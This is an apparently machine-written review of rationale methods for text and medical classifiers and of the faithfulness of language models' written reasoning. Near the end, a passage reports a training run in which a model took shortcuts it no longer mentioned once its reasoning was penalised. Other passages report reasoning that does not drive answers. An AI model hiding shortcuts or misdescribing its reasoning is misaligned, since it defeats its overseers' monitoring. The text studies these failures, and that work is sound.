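Suppose a dataset has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and all of them contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the label. Suppose also that the generator, partly by accident, selects a full stop from 400 of the positive reviews and 100 of the negative ones. Of the 500 selections with a full stop that the encoder receives, 80% come from positive reviews. The encoder learns to associate full stops with positive labels, which rewards the generator for selecting them from positive reviews and strengthens the correlation. The covert code can therefore arise without any flaw in the data. In an example the researchers admit they cherry-picked, a trained model selected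 only "." to justify a positive rating for a beer's appearance.

They also had a generator select 10% of each review at random and trained an encoder on these fragments. The encoder reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. An encoder trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little evidence. The first encoder did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training set. The experiment shows that an encoder can fit meaningless selections, but it doesn't show that this usually happens when the generator is trained to select useful text.

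A second test examined normally trained models. Liu and colleagues trained an "attacker" network to select words from each review that would make the encoder give the wrong answer, and it very often succeeded. Some of these successes may have been legitimate, since a positive review can contain a real complaint. The fix is to use the same attacker during training and teach the encoder to answer 50–50 on any such words the attacker finds. After this training, attacks succeeded only about half the time.

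In all nine comparisons on beer reviews, the repair brought the model's selected words closer to those people had marked. The researchers measured this match by F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. F1 rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points out of 100. The researchers used the same random seed for every text experiment, so the size of any one gain is uncertain, but gains in all nine comparisons are unlikely to be luck.

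The problem is clearest in the hotel reviews, where the unrepaired model predicted service ratings with 97.5% accuracy but its rationales had an F1 of only 33.5. The repair raised F1 to 47.1 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 97.0%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the repaired model.

This is a problem for Dai and Goebel, who judge rationales by how well a model predicts from a limited share of the text. A covert code would score very well on that measure. Comparing rationales with human marks can penalise a faithful one, as in their example of the hospital's name, but it would expose a model that selects full stops as its rationale.

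### How well the repairs work

*Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares several methods on beer reviews. The paper's own method trains the encoder so that its predictions and internal features for the rationale are similar to those for the full text. The table shows each method's precision when it selected about 8% or 9% of the text.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
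|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and encoder | 13.5 | 30.3 | 28.2 |
| With a third network reading the unselected words | 15.8 | 48.9 | 14.2 |
| Invariant rationalization | 49.5 | 48.2 | 32.8 |
| Distribution matching | 80.1 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

The basic method scored 13.5% on appearance, compared with 96.3% in the original paper. The figures are not directly comparable because the two experiments prepared the reviews differently and selected different amounts of text. Still, the gap is large enough that the original result may have depended heavily on carefully chosen training data.

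The third network improved results on aroma, barely changed them on appearance and worsened them on palate. It was designed to stop the generator from leaving evidence out of the rationale, which does not help much if the generator has picked the wrong evidence. The last row overstates the benefit of distribution matching because Huang and colleagues built it on a system whose generator also receives the correct label, unlike the basic method's.

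Brinner and Zarrieß compared unsupervised methods with a model trained on human rationales. The two tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to decide which of ten hypotheses about invasive species a scientific abstract addressed. The table shows each model's F1, from 0 to 1, when it selected as many words as people had marked.

| Model | Film reviews | Scientific abstracts |
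|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.312 | 0.222 |
| Generator and encoder | 0.508 | 0.270 |
| With a third network (2019) | 0.465 | 0.286 |
| With a weighted-input predictor (2021) | 0.486 | 0.264 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's model | 0.544 | 0.416 |
| Trained on human rationales | 0.626 | 0.509 |

The basic method closed 62% of the gap between random selection and the supervised model on film reviews, but only 17% on the abstracts. Most research on this method has used reviews, and its success there may not carry over to technical text. Neither of the older fixes made much difference.

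Brinner and Zarrieß's model did far better on the abstracts. It is a single network that learns to classify the full text and score each word at the same time. Training rewards the network when the high-scoring words alone support the answer and the remaining words do not. The classifier never has to work from fragments, so it loses no accuracy. However, its prediction can depend on any word in the text, so it lacks the main advantage of the original design.

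Although the supervised model did better on some measures, it was worse than the new model at finding whole passages in film reviews. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to its training data, in which annotators had marked less of the evidence than in the test reviews. For some purposes, training on incomplete human rationales can therefore be worse than training on none.

### What the design guarantees

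With a separate generator and encoder, changing an unselected word can change the prediction only by changing the selection. This can happen because the generator reads the whole note. Suppose it selects "fever" from notes that mention the Northside Clinic and "cough" from all others, and the encoder predicts "pneumonia" whenever it receives "fever". The doctor sees a diagnosis of pneumonia with "fever" highlighted. The clinic's name determined that diagnosis, even though "fever" is a real symptom that a human annotator would have marked, and the encoder used nothing else.

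This is harder to catch than a code made of full stops because the rationale looks right, so comparing it with human marks would not expose the problem. A developer could change the clinic's name, run both networks again and see whether the diagnosis changed, but they would first have to think of the clinic as a possible cause.

### Medical codes without marked evidence

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test in medicine, in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. They trained a network to predict billing codes from full hospital discharge summaries, then scored the words with a post-hoc method, so the guarantee about unselected words does not apply here. They tested whether the highlighted words could match the evidence marked by professional coders in MDACE as closely as a supervised model's highlights did.

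The researchers changed both the scoring and the training. The new score multiplies a word's attention weight by a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in that word. Suppose "endocarditis" has an attention weight of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.4, while an asterisk has 0.4 and 0.05. Attention alone would rank the asterisk first, but multiplying gives 0.12 for "endocarditis" and 0.02 for the asterisk, which reverses the order. This matters because attention often falls on punctuation and similar symbols, which made up 32.2% of the test records but only 5.8% of the evidence that coders marked.

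Their best training method masks about 90% of each record, keeping the parts from which the network can still predict nearly the same codes. It then trains the network to give the same answers with and without the mask, to discourage it from relying on irrelevant words.

The table shows F1 out of 100, averaged over ten training runs. Scores typically varied by 2 to 6 points from run to run.

| Training | Attention alone | Combined score |
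|---|---|---|
| Codes only | 36.6 | 41.5 |
| Codes only, with masking | 37.0 | 41.9 |
| Codes, plus marked evidence in 181 records | 42.2 | 43.0 |

The paper's title is based on a comparison between 41.9 for the new unsupervised method and 42.2 for the earlier supervised one. But only the unsupervised model uses the better scoring method in that comparison. When both use it, the supervised model leads by 1.1 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

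Most of the improvement came from the scoring rather than the masking. Simply ignoring punctuation raised the attention score of the model trained on codes alone from 36.5 to 40.2. This was about two-thirds of the gain from the marked evidence, and it required no coders. Edin and colleagues suspect that the human rationales mainly corrected the attention weights without changing how the model reached its answers, because the benefit appeared only in scores that use attention. Ferreira and colleagues' film-review experiments also suggest this.

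The unsupervised method still needed some marked evidence to set the cut-off score above which the software highlights a word. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on 60 records with marked evidence. Their main result does not depend on this choice. When they took the five highest-scoring words for each code instead of using a cut-off, the unsupervised method found 45.5% of the marked words and the earlier supervised method found 45.3%.

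#### A second look at the same models

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh and colleagues examined these models from the point of view of someone who might install one. They applied the combined scoring method to the best supervised model and the best unsupervised model, then compared the highlights from each with 586 pieces of marked evidence from 61 records.

The supervised model matched the coders' evidence exactly more often than the unsupervised model did. It also left fewer codes without any highlighted evidence and completely missed the marked evidence less often, which is consistent with its small lead in the table. The unsupervised model was usually close, though. Where only the supervised model matched exactly, the unsupervised model missed completely just twice. Beckh and colleagues compared a single run of each model, so chance may account for some of the difference.

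They recommend paying for marked evidence if exact matches are important, and say it may be unnecessary otherwise. A coder who only needs to find the right part of a long record can work with an approximate match, but an exact match is necessary when software attaches a quotation to a bill without anyone checking it.

Some of the misses were not real errors. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged that about half of the highlights that missed the marked passage had the same meaning as the coder's evidence. The models may have found another mention of the condition.

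The model also highlighted treatments as evidence for diagnoses. For shingles, it highlighted "shingles" but also "acyclovir", a drug that treats it. For high blood pressure, it included "ACE", from the name of a type of blood pressure drug. A prescription predicts the billing code well because it usually follows the diagnosis, but for the same reason it can't justify the diagnosis. Billing codes don't mark this difference, so training on more of them would not teach it to a model.

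### A few rationales and many labels

A developer can mark evidence in only some of the records. Edin and colleagues tested a supervised model trained on 47,719 records that had only codes and 181 (about 0.4% of the total) that also had marked evidence. The model learned to predict codes from all the records. For the 181, training also penalised any difference between its attention and the coders' marks. This penalty raised F1 by 5.6 points with attention alone and by 1.5 points with the combined score.

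The cost can be estimated from the pace of the MDACE inpatient team, which took about two hours per chart if its coders worked full time. That is probably too high for a project that needs only the discharge summaries used here, because the charts contained more notes.

| Records with marked evidence | Purpose | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Setting the cut-off | 120 |
| 61 | Testing | 120 |
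| 181 | Training the supervised model | 360 |
| 47,719 | Training, if coders marked every record | 95,000 |

The unsupervised method saves the 360 hours in the third row but still needs the 240 hours in the first two. A hospital could start with those 121 records and measure how good the unsupervised highlights are before deciding whether to pay for marking more. Edin and colleagues compared training on 181 marked records with training on none, so their results do not show whether 50 would have been enough or 1,000 would have increased the supervised model's advantage.

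## Can language models write the rationales instead of people?

Medical coders would need about 95,000 hours to mark the evidence in all the records that Edin and colleagues used for training. A language model can write a free-text rationale for each record without a coder reading it. This would save most of that time, if the rationales are sound and another model learns something useful from them.

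### Explaining a known answer

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give a strong language model, called the teacher, a case and its label.
2. Ask the teacher for the reasons behind the label.
3. Discard the rationales that fail an automatic check.
4. Train a second model, called the student, to produce the rationale and the label from the case alone.

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to 154,834 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database behind MDACE. Each case contains only what the hospital had recorded by the time it admitted the patient, and the labels are the diagnoses billed for the emergency visit. The teacher received the record and the diagnoses, and was told that its reasoning "must converge to these". It also had to cite only findings in the record and avoid starting a sentence with the name of the diagnosis. The teacher therefore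 knew the diagnoses from the start, although its text reads like a doctor working towards them. The paper acknowledges this, describing the text as a post-hoc explanation of a known label and not as a true reasoning trace.

A teacher model writes better rationales when it is given the label. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had two annotators score 100 rationales produced with different instructions, and those written with the label scored higher. Wrong labels led to repetitive and incoherent rationales, so the researchers first cleaned their labels by having three language models vote on each one and sending the disagreements to people.

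In medicine, a wrong label may be harder to spot. Suppose a hospital had wrongly recorded the fictional pneumonia patient as having heart failure. The teacher could cite his crackles and high blood pressure, which are both in the note and common in heart failure. This rationale would pass a check that every cited finding appears in the note.

The MDACE coders could confirm fewer than half of the original codes, so unsupported labels are not rare. Li and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each record supported its labels. Of 242,729 labels, 30.4% had no support in the record, and another 37.0% had only indirect support, such as an old diagnosis or a medicine the patient took at home. They removed the unsupported labels before asking for rationales. Four clinical experts then rechecked 1,000 cases, and at least three agreed with the model's judgment in 76% of them.

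Another approach is to withhold the label from the teacher and keep only the attempts that reach it. Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) did this for 10,400 hospital admissions in *MERLIN-DDx*. Their teachers listed the patient's symptoms, ranked the possible diagnoses, revised the ranking after seeing laboratory results, and assigned billing codes. At each stage a teacher made 30 attempts, and software scored them against the hospital's records or WikiDoc, a reader-edited medical encyclopedia. A first ranking passed if it placed the confirmed diagnosis first or second. If no attempt passed, the teacher tried again, for up to four rounds. If there was still no passing attempt, the training example kept its label but had no rationale.

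About a third of the training examples ended up this way. At the coding stage the share was 60%, and more than 99% of the successful attempts still had at least one code wrong or missing, so the researchers substituted the recorded codes. Between 34% and 40% of the reasons for individual codes were then placeholders, because the teacher had not written a reason for those codes.

### How clinicians rated the rationales

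Two clinicians on the MERLIN-DDx team rated rationales from 42 admissions without knowing the software's scores. They judged about 92% of the diagnosis-stage rationales valid, meaning the stated facts were in the note and supported the diagnosis. At the coding stage, only 67% supported the specific billing code.

The filter made no measurable difference to these ratings. Filtered rationales were about as good as those the same model wrote in a single pass, and accepted rationales were no better than rejected ones. The software's score had almost no correlation with the clinicians' ratings (between −0.12 and +0.07, where 0 means none). The score measures whether the teacher reached the recorded answer, but a teacher can reach that answer with poor reasons or give good reasons for a diagnosis that isn't in the record. The recorded answer can also be wrong. In a separate review of 350 cases,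 a clinician agreed with the reference diagnosis 77% of the time.

Ratings were lower for EarlyDx. A board-certified clinician reviewed 1,000 of its rationales and found 76% acceptable but fewer than a third fully sound. The two datasets used different cases and standards, so the figures do not show that MERLIN-DDx has better rationales. A short reason for one diagnosis is also easier to get right than a full account of an emergency visit.

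Many of the faults in EarlyDx came from treating an old condition as the current problem. When a patient with known cirrhosis arrives confused, the emergency is usually hepatic encephalopathy, in which a failing liver affects the brain, but the machine-written text concentrated on the cirrhosis. In another case, the labels were heart failure and anaemia, but the rationale described chronic lung disease and cited no evidence for either label. It still ended with the correct diagnosis because the teacher had been given the labels. All the reviewers rejected it.

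The procedure also teaches student models little about doubt. Li and colleagues compared a clinician's reasoning with their student model's for a woman with asthma and chronic lung disease. In 70 words, the clinician favoured a flare-up of her lung condition, but noted that her heart tracing made poor blood flow to the heart likely and wanted a blood test for it next. The student model wrote about 200 words supporting the flare-up and mentioned neither the competing diagnosis nor the test. Because the teacher model has to defend a known answer, its rationales contain few examples of weighing alternatives for the student to learn from. Yet in trials, the explanations that reduced automation bias were ones that made doctors compare alternatives.

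A rationale can also be measured by how much of a clinician's reasoning it contains. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on machine-written rationales derived from clinical guidelines. They tested it on case reports for which clinicians had written out the steps of their reasoning. MedGuideX covered 62.8% of those steps, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5.0, a much larger model from 2025.

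More than a third of the clinicians' steps were still missing, and higher coverage did not come with more accurate diagnosis. On the same case reports, GPT-5.0 was right 55.0% of the time and MedGuideX 41.4%. The comparison also doesn't show that training raised coverage, because it doesn't include a figure for the same model before training. Two physicians strongly preferred MedGuideX for completeness, by 36 judgments to 3, but the researchers had selected the cases in a way that favoured its rationales.

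### Do machine-written rationales make a model more accurate?

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as identifying a text's topic or the opinion it expresses, and had a commercial language model write 252,507 rationales. They trained student models of several sizes in five ways and tested them on five of the tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100, with model size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

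| What the student learned to produce | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label or rationale, one shared loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Label and rationale, separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Most of the methods made the student worse than training on labels alone. The researchers attribute this partly to length. Language models learn one token at a time, and the usual loss is an average over all tokens:

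shared loss = (total loss on label tokens + total loss on rationale tokens) / number of tokens

Suppose a label has 2 tokens with a loss of 1.0 each, and its rationale has 98 tokens with a loss of 0.5 each. The shared loss is (2 + 49) / 100 = 0.51, and the label contributes only 0.02, or about 4%. The student can therefore get a low loss by learning to write fluent rationales while neglecting the answer. The last method in the table averages the two parts separately and adds the results, which gives 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the label accounts for two-thirds of the loss.

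This method beat label-only training at every size when the student answered straight away, but by only 0.3 to 0.4 points for the two larger models in the table. When the 7-billion-parameter version wrote a rationale first, its score fell from 88.8 to 81.8. The researchers examined errors caused by writing first and found that the student had usually misread part of the text rather than reasoned badly from it. A developer who wanted both the accuracy and an explanation would have to ask for the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

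Machine-written rationales helped more on tasks absent from the training data, just as human rationales had helped more on unfamiliar reviews. Training with separate losses raised the smallest student's score on an unfamiliar reading task from 28.2 with labels alone to 39.4, but raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score only from 80.8 to 81.4. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

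#### Two medical datasets that disagree

Li and colleagues trained student models of two sizes either to give the diagnoses alone or to write a rationale first. They also varied how many hours of post-admission patient records the models received. The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Records up to | 2 billion, diagnoses only | 2 billion, with rationale | 4 billion, diagnoses only | 4 billion, with rationale |
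|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0.434 | 0.287 | 0.446 | 0.434 |
| 6 hours later | 0.456 | 0.410 | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| 24 hours later | 0.498 | 0.335 | 0.502 | 0.476 |

Rationales lowered the score in all six comparisons. The loss was always smaller for the larger student, but two sizes are too few to predict that it would disappear in a still larger model. The researchers conclude that a capable enough model can explain itself with almost no loss in score, citing the six-hour row, where the loss shrinks from 0.046 for the small student to 0.008 for the larger one. The other rows give weaker support for this conclusion. With 24 hours of records, the larger student still lost 0.026.

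Li and colleagues also warn other researchers that the rationales "must not be used as reasoning supervision", although they trained their own main model on them. The warning seems sound given the clinician's ratings and these results.

MERLIN-DDx suggests the opposite. Frick and colleagues compared student models trained on their rationales with student models trained on the same cases and codes without the rationales. They scored the predicted billing codes by macro-F1, which weights rare and common codes equally, and by micro-F1, which pools all predictions, so common codes count more. Both are reported on a scale of 0 to 100.

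| Student size | Macro-F1: labels only → with rationales | Micro-F1: labels only → with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.5 → 10.4 | 33.4 → 43.6 |
| 8 billion | 11.3 → 13.0 | 44.1 → 39.8 |
| 14 billion | 14.5 → 18.2 | 47.0 → 48.8 |
| 32 billion | 16.6 → 20.9 | 47.3 → 50.7 |

Rationales raised macro-F1 at every model size. From 8 billion parameters upwards, they helped more with the less common codes than with the most common ones. EarlyDx reports only a pooled score in its comparison, so it could have missed a benefit for rare diagnoses. That can't be the whole explanation, since the pooled score, micro-F1, also rose for three of the four MERLIN-DDx students. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter student, the only one the researchers trained more than once, and its micro-F1 varied a lot between runs.

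Stricter filtering also raised macro-F1, even though it left fewer rationales to train on and the clinicians found them no better. The student may have improved because the filter removed text that led towards wrong answers, and apparently not because the medical arguments were better.

For an organisation with free labels, the more important alternative is a model trained on many more of them. Frick and colleagues tested one with only 345 million parameters, trained without rationales on 50 to 80 times as many admissions. Its macro-F1 was 25.5, compared with 20.9 for their best student. But it listed about three times as many codes per patient, and its micro-F1 was only 29.3, compared with the student's 50.7. A hospital might accept the extra false suggestions if catching rare conditions mattered more to it than giving its coders a short list.

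### From human step labels to automatic checks

Researchers training models to do mathematics made a similar change earlier, from human labels to automatic signals. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to mark about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as right or wrong, then trained a model to grade steps the same way. Software can now grade a step by having a model finish the solution from there many times and counting how often it reaches the known answer. If nine of ten attempts succeed from step three but only one of ten from step four, step four probably contains a mistake. Many developers don't grade steps at all and reward only a correct final answer. For formal proofs, a computer can check every line.

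No program can check a diagnosis in this way, but some medical decisions follow written rules. Shen and colleagues used language models to turn 841 guideline documents into 2,793 small programs. Each program takes facts about a patient, such as whether they are at least 65 or have a low kidney function score, and returns the recommended action. The researchers invented patients, ran the programs on them and had a language model describe the conditions that led to each result.

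These rationales differ from those in EarlyDx because the stated conditions did determine the label. They are therefore faithful to the program, but not necessarily to the student model that learns from them. On 300 cases from guidelines outside the training data, MedGuideX recommended the right action 68.3% of the time. Two language models judged whether its written reasoning applied the correct rule to the correct facts and led to that action. One accepted 58.9% of the answers and the other 60.1%. By their count, 12% to 14% of the right recommendations came with reasoning that did not justify them.

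In training, the student first imitated the written rationales, then made new attempts and received a reward when its final action matched the program's. When Shen and colleagues added a second reward, based on a language model's score of how well the reasoning agreed with the guideline, average accuracy on four medical tests fell from 58.9% to 56.2%, with a drop on every test. This is one experiment with one scoring method, but it fits the general move towards rewarding answers that software can check.

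Rewarding a model only for its answer does not train it to describe accurately how it reached that answer, so the faithfulness of its written reasoning has to be tested separately.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

One way to test this is to change the question and see whether the reasoning and the answer change too. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 language models this way on four sets of medical exam questions. Their software reversed the severity of a condition, negated a symptom or changed the patient's age or sex. In one example, a question about preventing acute mountain sickness became a question about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the drug acetazolamide, as it had before.

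For 11 models whose reasoning they had kept, the researchers recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The table gives the average share of cases, with two of the four figures calculated by subtraction.

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

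Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as cases where the reasoning is disconnected from the question. They consider the figure conservative because their word search tended to count too many mentions. When they used a language model to assess the reasoning's meaning instead, the figure was 74.3%.

Some of these cases have a more innocent explanation. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and agreed that for 98.5% of them, no edit had clearly made the original answer wrong. A model that took account of a patient's new age but left it out because it made no difference would be counted in the 72.9%, as would a good doctor who did the same. The mountain sickness example is more damaging because the model wrote the old word in place of the new one.

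The researchers therefore ran two other tests. In the first, they damaged the reasoning itself by cutting it short, deleting a step, swapping a key word, inserting an irrelevant sentence or reordering steps, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy typically stayed the same, and for 11 of the 14 models it changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. In the second, they asked nine models to answer with no written reasoning, and the typical model did 0.4 points better.

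These results show that the models did not need the reasoning to answer exam questions. They are weaker evidence about whether a model uses its reasoning when the reasoning is intact, because in the damage test the model still had the question and could work out the answer without it. Most of the models are small and date from 2023 to 2025. The audit included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 but examined only their answers, and it included none of the leading models of late 2026. Models that solve harder problems by writing many pages of reasoning may depend on that reasoning more.

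Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did. A decorative rationale can still cite real findings that a doctor can check. Afolabi and colleagues provide more direct evidence of unfaithfulness, because they planted the cause of each wrong answer and most of the explanations left it out.

On average, a student's answers can still depend on the kind of evidence its rationales cite. When Li and colleagues removed the radiology reports from their student's input, its F1 fell by 0.37 for fractures and 0.22 for pneumonia. Removing laboratory results hurt the diagnosis of acute kidney injury most. The teacher's rationales relied on the same sources, citing imaging as the main evidence for 94% of fractures. These results are reassuring about the model as a whole, but they would not reveal an individual patient whose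 diagnosis rested on something else.

#### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Training a model to write better explanations can make it leave things out. In one training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

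The same could happen with a medical model. Suppose a hospital penalises its model for repeatedly citing "Northside Clinic" as a reason for pneumonia. The model might stop relying on the clinic's name, or it might keep relying on the name but cite consolidation instead, which would raise the quality ratings and remove the only visible sign of the fault. It is safer to rebalance the training data, as Lei and colleagues did with the beer reviews.

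### Which costs have fallen?

The cost of writing has fallen most. The clearest figures come from Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. They evaluated a program that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart, and several of them work for Canvas Medical, which sells it. They needed criteria for judging the program's output in 823 cases. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the work, including training. A language model produced one set for every case for about $14 in total.

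That is roughly $29.50 per set for a clinician and $0.02 for the model. Criteria state what a good chart entry should contain, while rationales explain why a diagnosis is correct. The clinicians also had to read each case and compare several versions of the output, so the price ratio may not hold for rationales. But both jobs require reading a medical case and writing a few informed sentences about it, and even a much smaller price gap would matter. For MERLIN-DDx, generating the rationales took about 1,100 hours of computing on high-end chips, or around six minutes per admission for three teachers combined.

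Expert checking has not become cheaper in the same way. An early experiment in *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (Goel, Gueta and colleagues, 2023) shows why. In one arm, annotators marked the medicines, doses and related details in hospital discharge summaries, and an expert then corrected the marks. In the other, a language model made the first draft. The second and third columns show minutes per document, and the last two show the hours needed for 50,000 documents.

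| First draft by | Drafting by a person | Expert correction | Total human hours | Expert correction hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 17.6 | 9.1 | 22,000 | 7,600 |
| A language model | 0 | 11.3 | 9,400 | 9,400 |

Using the model cut human time by 58% with no loss of final quality. All of the time saved was on the first draft, and experts spent about two minutes longer correcting the model's work than a colleague's. Better models than the one from 2023 should make fewer mistakes, but an expert still has to read the document to check for them, and checking a chain of medical reasoning is probably slower than checking a list of medicines.

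A developer can save most of this time by checking only a sample. Checking 1,000 documents at 11.3 minutes each would take about 190 hours. The developer can then estimate how many rationales are bad, but not which ones. If 24% were unacceptable, as in EarlyDx, a training set of 50,000 would contain about 12,000 bad rationales. The developer could try to find them with an automatic filter, but the one in MERLIN-DDx did not separate the rationales clinicians liked from the ones they didn't.

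Replacing people with language models is even harder for test sets. If one language model writes the rationales and another grades them, both may accept the same bad argument. The coverage figure for MedGuideX could be calculated only because clinicians had already written out their reasoning for the case reports. DiReCT, which contains physicians' reasoning for 511 notes, serves the same purpose, and Frick and colleagues describe it as a resource for evaluation only.

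Such test sets need not be large, but very small ones give imprecise estimates. The 42 admissions that clinicians reviewed for MERLIN-DDx were enough to cast doubt on its filter, but too few to rule out that the filter had improved the coding rationales by 14 percentage points or made them worse by 17.
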